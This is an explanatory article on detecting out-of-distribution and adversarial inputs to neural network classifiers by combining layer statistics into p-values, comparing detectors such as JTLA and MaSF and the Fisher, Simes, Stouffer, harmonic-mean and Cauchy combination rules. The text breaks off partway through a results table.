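# Combining several test statistics into one detector: multivariate p-values, their accuracy, their cost and their resistance to informed attackers

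## What such a detector tests, and why one statistic is not enough

A neural network classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. It passes the input through a series of layers, each of which turns the list of numbers it receives into a new list, called the layer representation. The last layer gives a probability for each class, and the network predicts the class with the highest probability. It has no way to output "none of these", so a network with ten classes assigns any picture to one of the ten, often with high confidence. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (Lee, Park and Kang, 2026) gives the example of a giraffe that a network labels as a horse with a confidence of 0.96.

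The giraffe is an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, meaning that the training data contained nothing of its kind. An adversarial input is an ordinary input that someone has deliberately altered. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines adversarial examples as modified samples that stay similar to the original but make the model give the prediction the attacker chose. Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers*, treat both as anomalies and try to detect them from the layer representations.

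The detectors discussed here use what a trained classifier computes to determine whether to raise an alarm. Unlike defences that retrain the classifier or change its structure, they leave it unchanged. *A Statistical Framework for Efficient Out of Distribution Detection in Deep Neural Networks* (Haroush, Frostig and colleagues, 2021) calls them "observers". The classifier keeps its accuracy, but each input requires extra computing and memory.

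### The test and its p-value

The detector runs a hypothesis test on every input. The null hypothesis is that the input is normal, meaning that it comes from the same distribution as the data the developers built the classifier for. The alternative is that it comes from any other distribution.

Haroush and colleagues distinguish two hypotheses under which an image counts as normal: that it belongs to any of the known classes, or that it belongs to the class the network predicted. The choice matters for adversarial inputs, because a photograph of a cat, altered so that the network classifies it as a dog, may look unremarkable among photographs in general but very odd among dogs. Rejecting the second hypothesis therefore flags misclassified images as well as OOD ones.

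To run the test, the detector computes a test statistic T, a single number that is larger when the input looks more unusual. The distribution of T over normal inputs is its null distribution. If the observed value is t, the p-value is the probability that a normal input gives a value of t or more:

p = P(T ≥ t), for normal inputs.

The detector flags the input when p is at most a chosen level a. Its false positive rate is the share of normal inputs it flags, and its detection rate, which statisticians call power, is the share of anomalous inputs it flags.

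The p-value is useful because its behaviour on normal inputs is the same whatever the statistic. Suppose that 3% of normal inputs score 7.2 or more, so that a score of exactly 7.2 has a p-value of 0.03. The normal inputs with a p-value of 0.03 or less are the ones that score 7.2 or more, and they make up 3% of the total. The argument works at every level. If F is the cumulative distribution function of T on normal inputs, and F is continuous, then the p-value of a random normal input is 1 − F(T), and

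P(1 − F(T) ≤ a) = P(T ≥ t_a) = a,

where t_a is the score that a share a of normal inputs reach or exceed. The p-values of normal inputs therefore spread evenly between 0 and 1, which is to say that they follow a uniform distribution. If scores can tie, the probability may fall below a but never rises above it, and that is all a valid p-value requires.

The p-values of anomalies follow no such rule. They cluster near 0 if the statistic responds to the anomalies, but may be large if it doesn't. Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues (2022) point out in *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that a large p-value is therefore no evidence that an input is normal. They also note that nobody can guarantee a detection rate in theory without prior information about the anomalies. Researchers therefore have to measure detection, although they can prove results about false alarms.

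### Estimating the p-value by ranking

In practice nobody knows the null distribution of a statistic inside a neural network. The usual remedy is to keep back a calibration set of normal inputs, compute their scores, and rank the new input among them. This gives the conformal p-value:

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as large as t) / (1 + size of the calibration set).

Suppose a detector has 99 calibration inputs and a new input scores 7.2. If three of the calibration inputs score 7.2 or more, then p = (1 + 3) / (1 + 99) = 0.04. The detector flags the new input if its false positive rate is set to 5%, but not if it is set to 1%.

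The formula assumes exchangeability, which means that if the new input is normal, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. It assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution. The example has 100 scores, counting the new one, so the p-value is 0.05 or less only if the new score is among the five largest. For a normal input, the probability of this is 5/100. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) proves the general result in this way and explains the added 1. Without it, a normal input that outscored the whole calibration set would have a p-value of exactly 0, and the detector would flag it however strict the level.

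Ranking limits the resolution of the p-value. With n calibration inputs, it can only be a multiple of 1/(n + 1), so 19 inputs allow nothing smaller than 0.05. A detector needs at least 99 calibration inputs for a 1% false positive rate, and 999 for 0.1%. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, add that the calibration inputs must be separate from those used to fit the score, since otherwise their scores aren't comparable with those of new inputs. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, stress that the guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets one might have collected, so someone with an unlucky set can get more false alarms than the nominal level for as long as they use it.

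Conformal p-values are valid even when the score is uninformative. Scores from a random number generator would give valid p-values, but the detection rate would equal the false positive rate. A detector's quality therefore depends on what its statistics respond to.

### Why a single score fails

Scores that work well on one sort of anomaly often work badly on another. Magesh and colleagues tested several scores on DenseNet, a standard image network, which had been trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. At a 10% false positive rate, the energy score, which uses only the network's final outputs, detected 96.89% of images from LSUN, a collection of scenes, but only 42.40% of images from SVHN, which shows house numbers. In a second network, the results also varied by layer. Scores from some layers responded to scenes but hardly at all to house numbers, while scores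 from a layer in between did better on house numbers.

The problem also arises with language models. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, compared scores meant to show when a model is likely to give a false answer, and found that each tended to lose accuracy on some pairing of model and question set. Since a detector's operator does not know which anomalies will turn up, it is natural to compute several statistics and use them all.

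### Why raw statistics cannot simply be added

The first problem with adding up the statistics, the obvious way to combine them, is that their scales can differ. Suppose that on normal inputs one layer's statistic varies by about 1 and another's by about 100. An input whose first-layer statistic is 5 above average is extraordinary for that layer, but it adds only 5 to a sum that normally varies by about 100, so the sum in effect tests only the second layer.

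Lee and colleagues give an example of how much separation a mismatch of this sort can hide. In object detection, a network draws boxes around objects, and the typical score depends on the size of the box. They suppose that scores for normal boxes centre on 10 for small boxes and 0 for large ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, and that anomalies score 2 units higher on average in each group. Within either group, a random anomaly outscores a random normal box 92% of the time. If the detector ignores size, the figure drops to 71%, because an anomalous large box, with a score of about 2, ranks below almost every normal small box.

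*VoteAlign* (Wan and Yang, 2026) combines three scores computed from the layers of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Before averaging, it subtracts a reference value from each score and divides by the spread of that score on normal images. This helps by putting the scores on a common scale, but it doesn't change the shapes of their distributions. A value four units above the centre may occur regularly for a statistic with a long tail and be practically impossible for one without. Raghuram and colleagues found that the distributions change from layer to layer, so they convert each statistic to a p-value. A p-value of 0.01 has the same meaning at every layer, which is that one normal input in a hundred gives a result at least as extreme.

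### Two statistics and two kinds of anomaly

Adding the statistics can go wrong even when they share a scale and a shape. Magesh and colleagues show this with a simple case in which T1 and T2 are independent on normal inputs and each has a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. One detector tests the sum T1 + T2. The other computes a p-value for each statistic and raises an alarm if the smaller p-value is at most a/2 or the larger is at most a. Both detectors have a false positive rate of exactly a.

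If an anomaly shifts the means to (1, −1), the sum still has mean 0 and variance 2, so its distribution is the same as for normal inputs. The sum test therefore flags these anomalies no more often than it flags normal inputs. The separate tests can still detect the rise in T1. If the shift is (1, 1), the two increases add together and the sum test does better. The detection rates at a 5% false positive rate are as follows.

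| Shift in (T1, T2) | Test on the sum | Separate tests |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 41% | 32% |
| (2, 0) | 41% | 53% |
| (1, −1) | 5% | 17% |
| (3, −3) | 5% | 85% |

A shift of −1 means that the anomaly looks more ordinary than usual on one of the statistics. This happens with raw activations, where Haroush and colleagues test in both directions because outliers can appear in either tail.

No test can be the most powerful in every row. For any known shift (m1, m2), the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic theorem of hypothesis testing, shows that the most powerful test flags large values of m1·T1 + m2·T2. This is the sum T1 + T2 for a shift of (1, 1) and the difference T1 − T2 for (1, −1). The difference detects 41% of the (1, −1) anomalies but only 5% of the (1, 1) anomalies, so it is useless against the latter, as the sum is against (1, −1).

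Birnbaum (1954), in *Combining Independent Tests of Significance*, proved the corresponding result for rules that combine p-values. He showed that no single method is optimal in general and that the choice should depend on the kinds of tests to be combined. Heard and Rubin-Delanchy (2017), in *Choosing Between Methods of Combining p-values*, point out that his argument also shows that any rule whose result moves consistently with the p-values is optimal against some alternative. Such optimality is therefore a reason to choose a rule only if real anomalies resemble that alternative. Choosing a rule means guessing what anomalies look like, in particular whether they disturb many statistics a little or a few statistics a lot.

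Choosing how many statistics to include is also a bet. Haroush and colleagues warn that statistics which do not respond to an anomaly dilute the evidence from those that do. Suppose an anomaly shifts one Gaussian statistic by 2 standard deviations and leaves the rest unchanged. A 5% test on that statistic alone detects 64% of such anomalies. With two independent statistics, and an alarm when either p-value is at most 0.05/2, the detection rate is 53%. With twenty, and a threshold of 0.05/20, it is about 25%. Including more statistics helps guard against unforeseen anomalies, but it reduces power against any anomaly that one well-chosen statistic would have caught.

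### Measures of detection

Any detector can catch more anomalies by raising more false alarms, so a detection rate means little without the false positive rate. Haroush and colleagues report detection at 5% false positives, and Magesh and colleagues at 10%. Some papers instead report "FPR95", a confusing name because in OOD work it usually means the share of anomalies the detector misses when it accepts 95% of normal inputs.

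Other measures cover a range of thresholds. The ROC curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. The area under it (AUROC) equals the probability that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal input, and it fell from 92% to 71% in the example of the boxes. The partial area covers only false positive rates below a stated limit, such as 0.05 or 0.2. Average precision summarises precision, the share of flagged inputs that are anomalous, over all detection rates.

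Raghuram and colleagues use average precision and the partial area. They leave out the full AUROC because it tends to overstate how good a detector is when anomalies are rare. For example, if 10 inputs in 10,000 are anomalous, a detector with a 90% detection rate and a 5% false positive rate catches 9 of them and raises about 500 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are genuine. Some recent work therefore aims for a much lower false positive rate. Wan and Yang report 99.97% detection on attacks directed at the classifier alone, with 27 false alarms among 100,000 normal images.

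### From many statistics to one p-value

There are two ways to turn a vector of statistics into a single decision with a known false positive rate. One is to compute a p-value for each statistic and merge them with a combination rule, such as Fisher's or Simes's formula. Haroush and colleagues do this across the layers of image classifiers, and *Polysemantic Dropout* (2025) applies the same idea to layers of a language model. The other is to estimate one joint p-value, which is the fraction of the null distribution that lies in regions at least as sparse as the one around the new vector. In the Gaussian example, the joint p-value depends only on the vector's distance from the origin, so shifts of (1, 1) and (1, −1) have the same detection rate, about 23%. That is lower than the sum's rate on the first shift and higher than the separate tests' rate on the second. Raghuram and colleagues built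 both methods into one framework, JTLA (Joint statistical Testing across DNN Layers for Anomalies), and compared them on the same networks.

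## Building the statistic vector from a network's layers

Both methods of computing a p-value start from a vector of statistics, which the detector computes from numbers the classifier already produces. For example, Raghuram and colleagues used the network ResNet-34 to classify CIFAR-10 photographs. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers. The first layer slides 64 small filters across the photograph and outputs each filter's response at each position. The responses of one filter form a 32 by 32 grid called a channel, so the 64 channels contain 65,536 numbers. Four blocks of layers then increase the number of channels to 512 and shrink the grid to 4 by 4. The network averages each channel over its 16 positions and uses the 512 averages to compute a number called a logit for each of the ten classes. The softmax function exponentiates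 the logits and divides each exponential by their sum, which gives the class probabilities.

JTLA records eight representations along this path: the photograph itself, the outputs of the first layer and of the four blocks, the 512 averages, and the ten logits. MaSF (Max-Simes-Fisher), Haroush and colleagues' detector, uses the output of every convolutional and fully connected layer. Detectors differ in how they condense these long lists of numbers into statistics.

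### Energy, distances, correlations and maxima

The energy score needs only the logits z_1, …, z_K. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define it as

E(x) = −T · log Σ exp(z_k / T),

where T is a constant called the temperature. With T = 1, the energy is close to the negative of the largest logit, so it is low when the network responds strongly to some class. The softmax probabilities lose this information, because they depend only on the differences between logits. Logits of (10, 2, 1) and (7, −1, −2) give the same probabilities, but their energies are about −10 and −7. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a network trained on CIFAR-10 gave one of its own test images a top probability of 1.0 and a house number 0.99. The energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

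Some classes get larger logits than others on normal data even when the evidence for them is no stronger, and this biases the energy. *TriScore* (2026) tries to correct the bias by subtracting each class's average logit on normal data before computing the energy.

For the deeper layers, a natural statistic is the distance to the nearest class. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, average each channel to get a vector f, then compute the mean μ_c of f for every class in the training data and one covariance matrix Σ that all classes share. The squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class is

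d(x) = min over c of (f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c).

The inverse covariance scales distance in each direction relative to how much normal images vary in that direction. Suppose two features each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9 within a class. An image that lies 2 above the class mean on both features has a squared distance of 4.2. An image that lies 2 above on one and 2 below on the other has a squared distance of 80, although both images are the same Euclidean distance from the mean.

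The distance is a good summary if the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution. Lee and colleagues (2018) argue that they do because Gaussian classes with a shared covariance give class probabilities of exactly the softmax form. Other distributions give the same form, so this doesn't prove that the features are Gaussian. But Lee and colleagues also found that assigning each image to the nearest class mean was about as accurate as the network's own prediction. Raghuram and colleagues doubt that the assumption suits the intermediate layers, where representations are high-dimensional, activations are often non-negative, and one class may form several clusters. They also point out that the nearest class can differ between layers and need not be the class the network predicted.

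Sastry and Oore (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices*, measure which channels respond together. If F is the matrix with one row per channel and one column per position, the Gram matrix F Fᵀ contains, for each pair of channels, the sum over positions of the product of their responses. They also raise the responses to powers from 2 to 10 before multiplying, which gives more weight to strong responses, and then take the corresponding root of each entry. For every class, they store the smallest and largest value of each entry among the training images that the network assigned to that class. The deviation of a new value v is

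- 0 if v lies between the stored minimum and maximum,
- (min − v) / |min| if v is below the minimum,
- (v − max) / |max| if v is above the maximum.

If the stored range is 20 to 50, for example, a value of 65 has a deviation of 0.3. The layer's statistic is the sum of all the deviations. A layer with 512 channels has 131,328 distinct entries for each power, so Sastry and Oore track the 512 row sums instead. This changed their results by less than 0.5%.

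MaSF keeps only the largest response in each channel. A maximum preserves a single strong response that an average over the grid would dilute. Haroush and colleagues found that the maximum detected 96.4% of OOD images at 5% false positives, compared with 91.1% for the average. Each channel gets a two-sided p-value, which is twice the smaller of the two tail probabilities. If 1% of normal images have a maximum as low as the one observed, the p-value is 0.02.

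A statistic vector can mix these types. Magesh and colleagues used a vector with eleven entries for ResNet-34: five Mahalanobis distances, five Gram deviations and the energy.

### Counting the classes of the nearest neighbours

JTLA's own statistic makes no assumption about the shape of the classes. The detector stores the layer representations of a set of labelled normal images that were not used to train the network. For each new input, it finds the k nearest stored images at each layer and counts how many belong to each class. With n stored images, k is n^0.4 rounded up, so 8,000 images give k = 37.

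Suppose the network predicts "dog". The stored images that it also classified as dogs show what neighbours to expect at this layer. Let π_i be the probability that a neighbour of such an image belongs to class i. If the k neighbours were independent draws, the probability of the counts k_1, …, k_m would follow the multinomial formula

k! / (k_1! ⋯ k_m!) · π_1^k_1 ⋯ π_m^k_m.

A likelihood-ratio test compares this with the highest probability that any set of class probabilities q_1, …, q_m could give the same counts. To find the best set, maximise Σ k_i log q_i while keeping the sum of the q_i at 1. At the maximum, k_i / q_i has the same value for every class, so q_i = k_i / k, the observed share. The factorials cancel when one probability is divided by the other, and the logarithm of the ratio is

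T = Σ k_i log(k_i / (k π_i)).

T is 0 if the observed shares match the expected ones exactly, and positive otherwise. A class with no neighbours contributes nothing to the sum. Raghuram and colleagues estimate the π_i from the stored images and add a small count to every class, because an estimate of 0 would make T infinite if any neighbour came from that class.

Take k = 10 and three classes, and suppose that the neighbours of a predicted dog are dogs with probability 0.7, cats with probability 0.2 and ships with probability 0.1. Six dogs, three cats and one ship give

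T = 6 log(6/7) + 3 log(3/2) + 1 log(1/1) = −0.92 + 1.22 + 0 = 0.29.

With two dogs, seven cats and one ship, T rises to 6.26. With two dogs, one cat and seven ships, it is 10.42, because ships are rarer than cats among the neighbours of dogs. Raghuram and colleagues note that Deep kNN, an earlier detector, counts only how many neighbours are in the predicted class and how many are not. It would count two dogs and eight others in both of these cases.

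The neighbours of a photograph are not independent draws, because they tend to resemble one another. A textbook approximation to the distribution of T could therefore be badly wrong. JTLA avoids this problem by ranking T among its values on normal images, so a wrong model reduces detection power but does not by itself distort the p-value.

A drawback of the formula is that T grows when the neighbourhood is purer than expected as well as when it is more mixed. Ten dogs out of ten give T = 10 log(10/7) = 3.57, whereas four dogs, three cats and three ships give 2.27. The effect is small at layers where nearly all neighbours share the predicted class. For example, if the expected share of dogs is 0.95, ten out of ten give T = 0.51.

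*p-DkNN* (Dziedzic, Rabanser and colleagues, 2022) uses the distances to the neighbours instead of the counts. At each layer, it tests whether the average distance differs between the classes present among the neighbours, then compares the classes in pairs with t-tests. The null hypothesis is that no class is closer than the others, so the system abstains by default. A small p-value is a reason to accept a prediction, whereas in JTLA it is a reason to raise an alarm.

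### One vector for each class

So far, the example has compared the input only with other images that the network classifies as dogs. JTLA also compares it with each class it might belong to, using the stored images whose correct label is that class. Suppose the expected shares of dogs, cats and ships are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 among the neighbours of true cats, and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 among those of true ships. The statistics for five inputs that the network classifies as dogs are then as follows.

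| Neighbours (dogs, cats, ships) | Compared with predicted dogs | Compared with true cats | Compared with true ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 2, 1 | 0.00 | 6.26 | 12.93 |
| 6, 3, 1 | 0.29 | 4.05 | 11.97 |
| 2, 7, 1 | 6.26 | 0.00 | 12.93 |
| 2, 1, 7 | 10.42 | 11.68 | 0.45 |
| 4, 3, 3 | 2.27 | 3.53 | 5.90 |

The third input is unusual for a dog but ordinary for a cat, as expected of a cat photograph that an attacker has altered. The last input fits none of the three classes well.

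JTLA also compares the input with images whose true class is dog. This comparison differs slightly from the one with images predicted to be dogs, because the network misclassifies some images. For m classes, each layer therefore yields m + 1 statistics, one for the predicted class and one for each possible true class. The detector collects them into m + 1 vectors with one entry per layer, so ten classes and eight layers give eleven vectors of eight numbers. JTLA turns each vector into one p-value, either with a combination rule or with aK-LPE, its estimator of the joint p-value.

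Haroush and colleagues use class comparisons differently when they test whether an image belongs to any known class. They compute a p-value for each class and keep the largest, so the test rejects an image only if it is unusual for every class. This test would probably accept the altered cat.

### Scores for adversarial and OOD inputs

Let q_pred be the p-value for the predicted class and q_c the p-value for a candidate true class c. JTLA's score for adversarial inputs is

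S = log( max q_c / q_pred ),

where the maximum runs over all classes except the predicted one. A successful attack starts from an image of one class and ends with a prediction of another. Raghuram and colleagues reason that the result should look unusual for the predicted class and fairly typical of the original one, which makes q_pred small and the numerator large.

An OOD input has no original class among those the network knows, so the numerator need not be large. For OOD detection, JTLA replaces the numerator with 1, which leaves −log q_pred. The invented p-values below, for inputs that a network classifies as dogs, show what the numerator contributes.

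| Input | q_pred | Largest q_c of another class | Adversarial score | OOD score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dog | 0.50 | 0.02 | −3.2 | 0.7 |
| Unusual dog | 0.01 | 0.001 | −2.3 | 4.6 |
| Unaltered cat that the network misclassifies | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Cat altered by an attacker | 0.01 | 0.60 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| Giraffe | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.7 | 4.6 |

The adversarial score separates the altered cat from the unusual dog, which the OOD score cannot do, but it gives the giraffe a much lower score than the altered cat. When Raghuram and colleagues tried both scores on adversarial inputs, the adversarial score, which includes the numerator, did better with every method of computing the p-values.

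Their reasoning cannot hold equally well at every layer, since an attack that changes the prediction must move the logits away from the original class. The score still works if the original class keeps a larger p-value than the predicted one over the layers as a whole. The number of classes may matter too. Raghuram and colleagues tested networks with ten classes. If a network had hundreds of similar classes, such as dog breeds, a normal image would often have a high p-value for some class other than its own.

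S is a ratio of p-values, so it is not itself a p-value. JTLA sets the alarm threshold so that the share of normal images scoring above it equals the desired false positive rate.

### Three ways to put statistics on one scale

To make the layers comparable, Sastry and Oore divide each layer's deviation by its average on normal validation images and add up the results. Another method, which Raghuram and colleagues cite from earlier work on adversarial inputs, computes a z-score by subtracting the mean on normal inputs and dividing by the standard deviation. A third method converts each statistic to a p-value.

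To compare the three, suppose that on normal inputs, layer A's statistic is Gaussian with mean 10 and standard deviation 2. Layer B's is exponential, with a long right tail, mean 10 and standard deviation 10.

| Layer and observed value | Divided by the mean | z-score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, 20 | 2 | 5 | 0.0000003 |
| B, 20 | 2 | 1 | 0.14 |
| A, 16 | 1.6 | 3 | 0.0013 |
| B, 40 | 4 | 3 | 0.018 |

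Dividing by the mean gives a value of 20 the same result at both layers, although that value is common at layer B and almost impossible at layer A. The z-score accounts for the spread of each distribution but not its shape, so a z-score of 3 or more occurs in about one in 740 normal inputs at layer A and one in 55 at layer B.

The p-values in the table come from the formulas for the two distributions, but a detector can estimate them by ranking instead. Ranking depends only on the order of the values, so squaring a positive statistic, taking its logarithm or doubling it leaves the p-value unchanged. For the Mahalanobis distance, one could instead use the chi-squared distribution, but the p-value would then be only as accurate as the assumption that the features are Gaussian.

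MaSF converts statistics to p-values at several levels. It computes a p-value for each channel and combines these into one statistic for the layer. It then converts the layer's statistic to a p-value too, because layers with more channels would otherwise dominate the result.

Ranking ignores how far a value lies beyond the largest one in the calibration set. With 800 normal images of a class, every statistic larger than all 800 of theirs gets the same p-value, 1/801, whether it exceeds the maximum slightly or a hundredfold. A z-score would preserve the difference. Splitting the calibration data by class makes this limitation worse, since each ranking then uses only a fraction of the images.

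### Learning the weights from known anomalies

Many earlier detectors did without a common scale and learned from examples how much weight to give each layer. Lee and colleagues (2018) computed the Mahalanobis distance at each layer and trained a logistic regression to tell normal images from anomalies. For a statistic vector t, such a model estimates the probability of an anomaly as

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−w·t − b)),

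where the weights w and the constant b come from the training examples. P exceeds a threshold τ exactly when w·t is greater than log(τ / (1 − τ)) − b, so the detector amounts to a weighted sum of the statistics with a cut-off. The weights can compensate for differences in scale, and a layer that doesn't help gets a weight near zero.

This method works well if the examples resemble later anomalies. In the Gaussian case with two statistics, logistic regression would learn the weights of the most powerful test for the shift in its examples. But a detector trained on a shift of (1, 1) would in effect use the sum T1 + T2, and so miss a shift of (1, −1).

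In their main OOD experiments, Lee and colleagues (2018) tuned the detector on 1,000 normal images and 1,000 images from the OOD collection they tested it on. An operator may have no such OOD images, so in a second set-up they tuned it on adversarial images from the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a simple attack that changes each pixel by a small fixed amount in the direction that increases the classifier's error. With this change, the share of house-number images detected at 5% false positives fell from 91.9% to 41.9% for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 (photographs in a hundred classes). For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, detection of LSUN scenes stayed at 97.2%. The two set-ups differed in both the layer weights and the size of a small correction to the input, so the weights alone may not explain the fall.

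The same problem can arise between attacks. On a ResNet trained on house numbers, the AUROC for the DeepFool attack was 95.7% when the detector had learned from DeepFool examples and 72.2% when it had learned from FGSM examples. For the Carlini–Wagner attack on a CIFAR-10 network, the difference was only about two points. Without examples of the new anomaly, an operator can't tell whether the drop will be large or small.

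The p-value method and Sastry and Oore's division by the mean both need only normal inputs. With the p-value method, the designer still has to choose the statistics and, in JTLA, decide between the adversarial and the OOD score, which requires some idea of what kind of anomaly to expect.

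## Combining separate p-values with a formula

A combination rule turns the p-values from each layer into one number that the detector can compare with its false alarm level. The null hypothesis of the combined test is that the input is normal at every layer. Evidence against it can be sparse, with one or a few very small p-values among ordinary ones, or dense, with most p-values a little smaller than usual. Combination rules differ mainly in which of these two patterns they detect better.

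### Fisher's and Simes's rules

Fisher's rule in effect multiplies the p-values. With m of them, the statistic is

F = −2 Σ ln p_i.

The p-value of a normal input is uniform, so −2 ln p reaches x with probability e^(−x/2). This is the chi-squared distribution with 2 degrees of freedom. If the p-values are independent, their sum F has a chi-squared distribution with 2m degrees of freedom. Write P for the product of the p-values and L for −ln P. The probability that a normal input gives a product of P or less is then

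p = P · (1 + L + L²/2! + … + L^(m−1)/(m−1)!).

A tenfold drop in any p-value adds 4.6 to F, so four p-values of 0.1 give the same F as one of 0.0001 and three of 1.

Simes's rule sorts the p-values from p_(1), the smallest, to p_(m), and computes

p = min over i of (m/i) · p_(i).

Simes's rule multiplies the smallest of m p-values by m, the next by m/2, and so on up to the largest, which it leaves unchanged, and then takes the smallest result. The Bonferroni correction only multiplies the smallest p-value by m, because the more p-values there are, the more likely one is to be small by chance. Simes's result is never larger than Bonferroni's, and for independent p-values it is uniform on normal inputs. The "separate tests" in the Gaussian example with two statistics used Simes's rule with m = 2.

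Suppose that four layers give p-values of 0.001, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. The product is 0.00021 and L is 8.47, so Fisher's rule gives

0.00021 × (1 + 8.47 + 35.9 + 101.2) = 0.031.

For an input with p-values of 0.001, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, Simes's rule gives a combined p-value of 0.004, the smallest of 4 × 0.001, 2 × 0.5, 4/3 × 0.6 and 0.7. At a 1% false positive rate, Simes's rule flags this input and Fisher's does not.

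Suppose the p-values are 0.05, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.10. None is remarkable alone, but a normal input would rarely have four this small. Their product is 0.000024 and L is 10.64, so Fisher's rule gives 0.006. Simes's rule takes the smallest of 0.20, 0.12, 0.107 and 0.10, which is 0.10, so only Fisher's rule flags the input.

These results assume independent p-values. Layers of one network are usually correlated, which can make the chi-squared formula raise too many false alarms.

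### Stouffer's rule, the harmonic mean and the Cauchy combination

Stouffer's rule converts each p-value to the Gaussian score that would produce it, z_i = Φ⁻¹(1 − p_i), where Φ is the standard Gaussian distribution function. It then computes

Z = (z_1 + … + z_m) / √m,

which is again standard Gaussian for a normal input with independent p-values. It favours evenly dense evidence. For two Gaussian statistics that shift by the same amount, *A Unified Combination Framework for Dependent Tests* (2024) shows that no test is more powerful. A p-value above 0.5 has a negative z, so layers that look more ordinary than average count against an alarm.

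Wilson (2019), in *The harmonic mean p-value for combining dependent tests*, wanted an alternative to the Bonferroni correction, which he considers too severe when there are many tests. His rule starts from

h = m / (1/p_1 + … + 1/p_m).

A p-value of 0.001 adds 1,000 to the denominator of h and one of 0.5 adds 2, so the smallest p-values dominate. The raw h is slightly too small to be a valid p-value. For two independent p-values, h is at most a with probability a + (a²/2) · ln(2/a − 1), which is 5.5% for a = 0.05. Wilson corrects this with the Landau distribution, a heavy-tailed distribution that approximates the distribution of 1/h on normal data.

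*Generalized mean p-values for combining dependent tests* (Wilson, Wang and Rustamov, 2020) places several rules in one family. A generalized mean raises each p-value to a power r, averages the results and takes the r-th root. As r approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which ranks inputs in the same order as Fisher's rule. At r = −1 it is the harmonic mean, and as r falls towards minus infinity it approaches the smallest p-value. Lowering r therefore makes the test less sensitive to dense evidence (many moderately small p-values) and more sensitive to sparse evidence (a few very small ones).

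The Cauchy combination of Liu and Xie (2018), in *Cauchy combination test*, uses the statistic

T = Σ w_i · tan((0.5 − p_i)π),

where the weights w_i sum to 1. For a normal input each tangent has a standard Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean. An average of independent standard Cauchy variables is again standard Cauchy, and so is an average of identical ones. Liu and Xie therefore use the same formula for the combined p-value in both cases,

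p = 1/2 − arctan(T)/π,

and they prove that, under mild conditions, correlation hardly affects it when p is very small. They also prove that the test's power is asymptotically optimal when the evidence is very sparse. Long, Li and colleagues (2021), in *The Cauchy Combination Test under Arbitrary Dependence Structures*, add that, under some conditions, it is at least as powerful as a test on the smallest p-value once the number of p-values becomes large.

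The five rules give the following results for the two sets of p-values above, with equal weights for the Cauchy rule.

| Rule | 0.001, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 | 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Stouffer | 0.12 | 0.002 |
| Fisher | 0.031 | 0.006 |
| Harmonic mean (raw) | 0.004 | 0.068 |
| Cauchy | 0.004 | 0.068 |
| Simes | 0.004 | 0.10 |

The harmonic mean and the Cauchy rule give similar results when the p-values are small because tan((0.5 − p)π) is then close to 1/(πp), so both rules in effect average the reciprocals. They differ when a p-value is close to 1. For an input with p-values of 0.001 and 0.999, the two tangents are 318 and −318, so they cancel and the Cauchy rule gives 0.5, as does Stouffer's. The harmonic mean and Simes's rule give 0.002, and Fisher's gives 0.008. An attacker who could push one layer's p-value close to 1 would therefore gain a lot against the Cauchy rule but little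 against the harmonic mean. When p-values are obtained by ranking, an input that scores below the whole calibration set has a p-value of exactly 1, for which both the tangent and Stouffer's z are minus infinity, so the detector has to cap its p-values first.

Rules for sparse evidence also need a larger calibration set, because they depend on very small p-values. If one layer out of eight has the smallest p-value that 800 calibration images allow, 1/801, and the others are unremarkable, Simes's rule gives 8/801, or about 0.01. Even if all eight layers have this p-value, the result is about 0.00125, so the rule can never flag an input at a 0.1% false positive rate. Fisher's rule can give results far below the smallest p-value that the calibration set allows. For example, it combines eight independent p-values of 0.01 into about two in a billion.

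### The rules on real networks

Raghuram and colleagues implemented Fisher's rule and the harmonic mean in JTLA. Their version of Fisher's rule adds the logarithms of the p-values and omits the chi-squared step. The omission does not affect detection of OOD inputs, because the step would not change the order of the scores and JTLA takes its threshold from normal images. For adversarial inputs, the score is the difference between two sums of logarithms, one for the most plausible other class and one for the predicted class.

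JTLA can add a term for every pair of layers, or 28 extra terms for eight layers. The term for a pair is the share of normal images whose statistics are at least as large at both layers. It helps detect images with high statistics at two layers that are seldom high together. The term is not strictly a p-value, because if the layers are independent, it equals the product of their p-values, which is 0.05 or less for about 20% of normal images. The threshold corrects for this, but the chi-squared formula would not.

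Dadalto, Alberge and colleagues (2024) compare the rules most directly in *Combine and Conquer*. They computed 14 OOD scores for ResNet-50, a network trained on ImageNet photographs in a thousand classes, and converted each score to a p-value by ranking. They combined the same p-values with each of seven rules and measured the AUROC on eight collections of OOD images. The table gives the average AUROC for five of the rules, along with their AUROC on NINCO, whose classes are close to ImageNet's, and on Textures.

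| Rule | Average | NINCO | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher | 89.8% | 84.3% | 96.4% |
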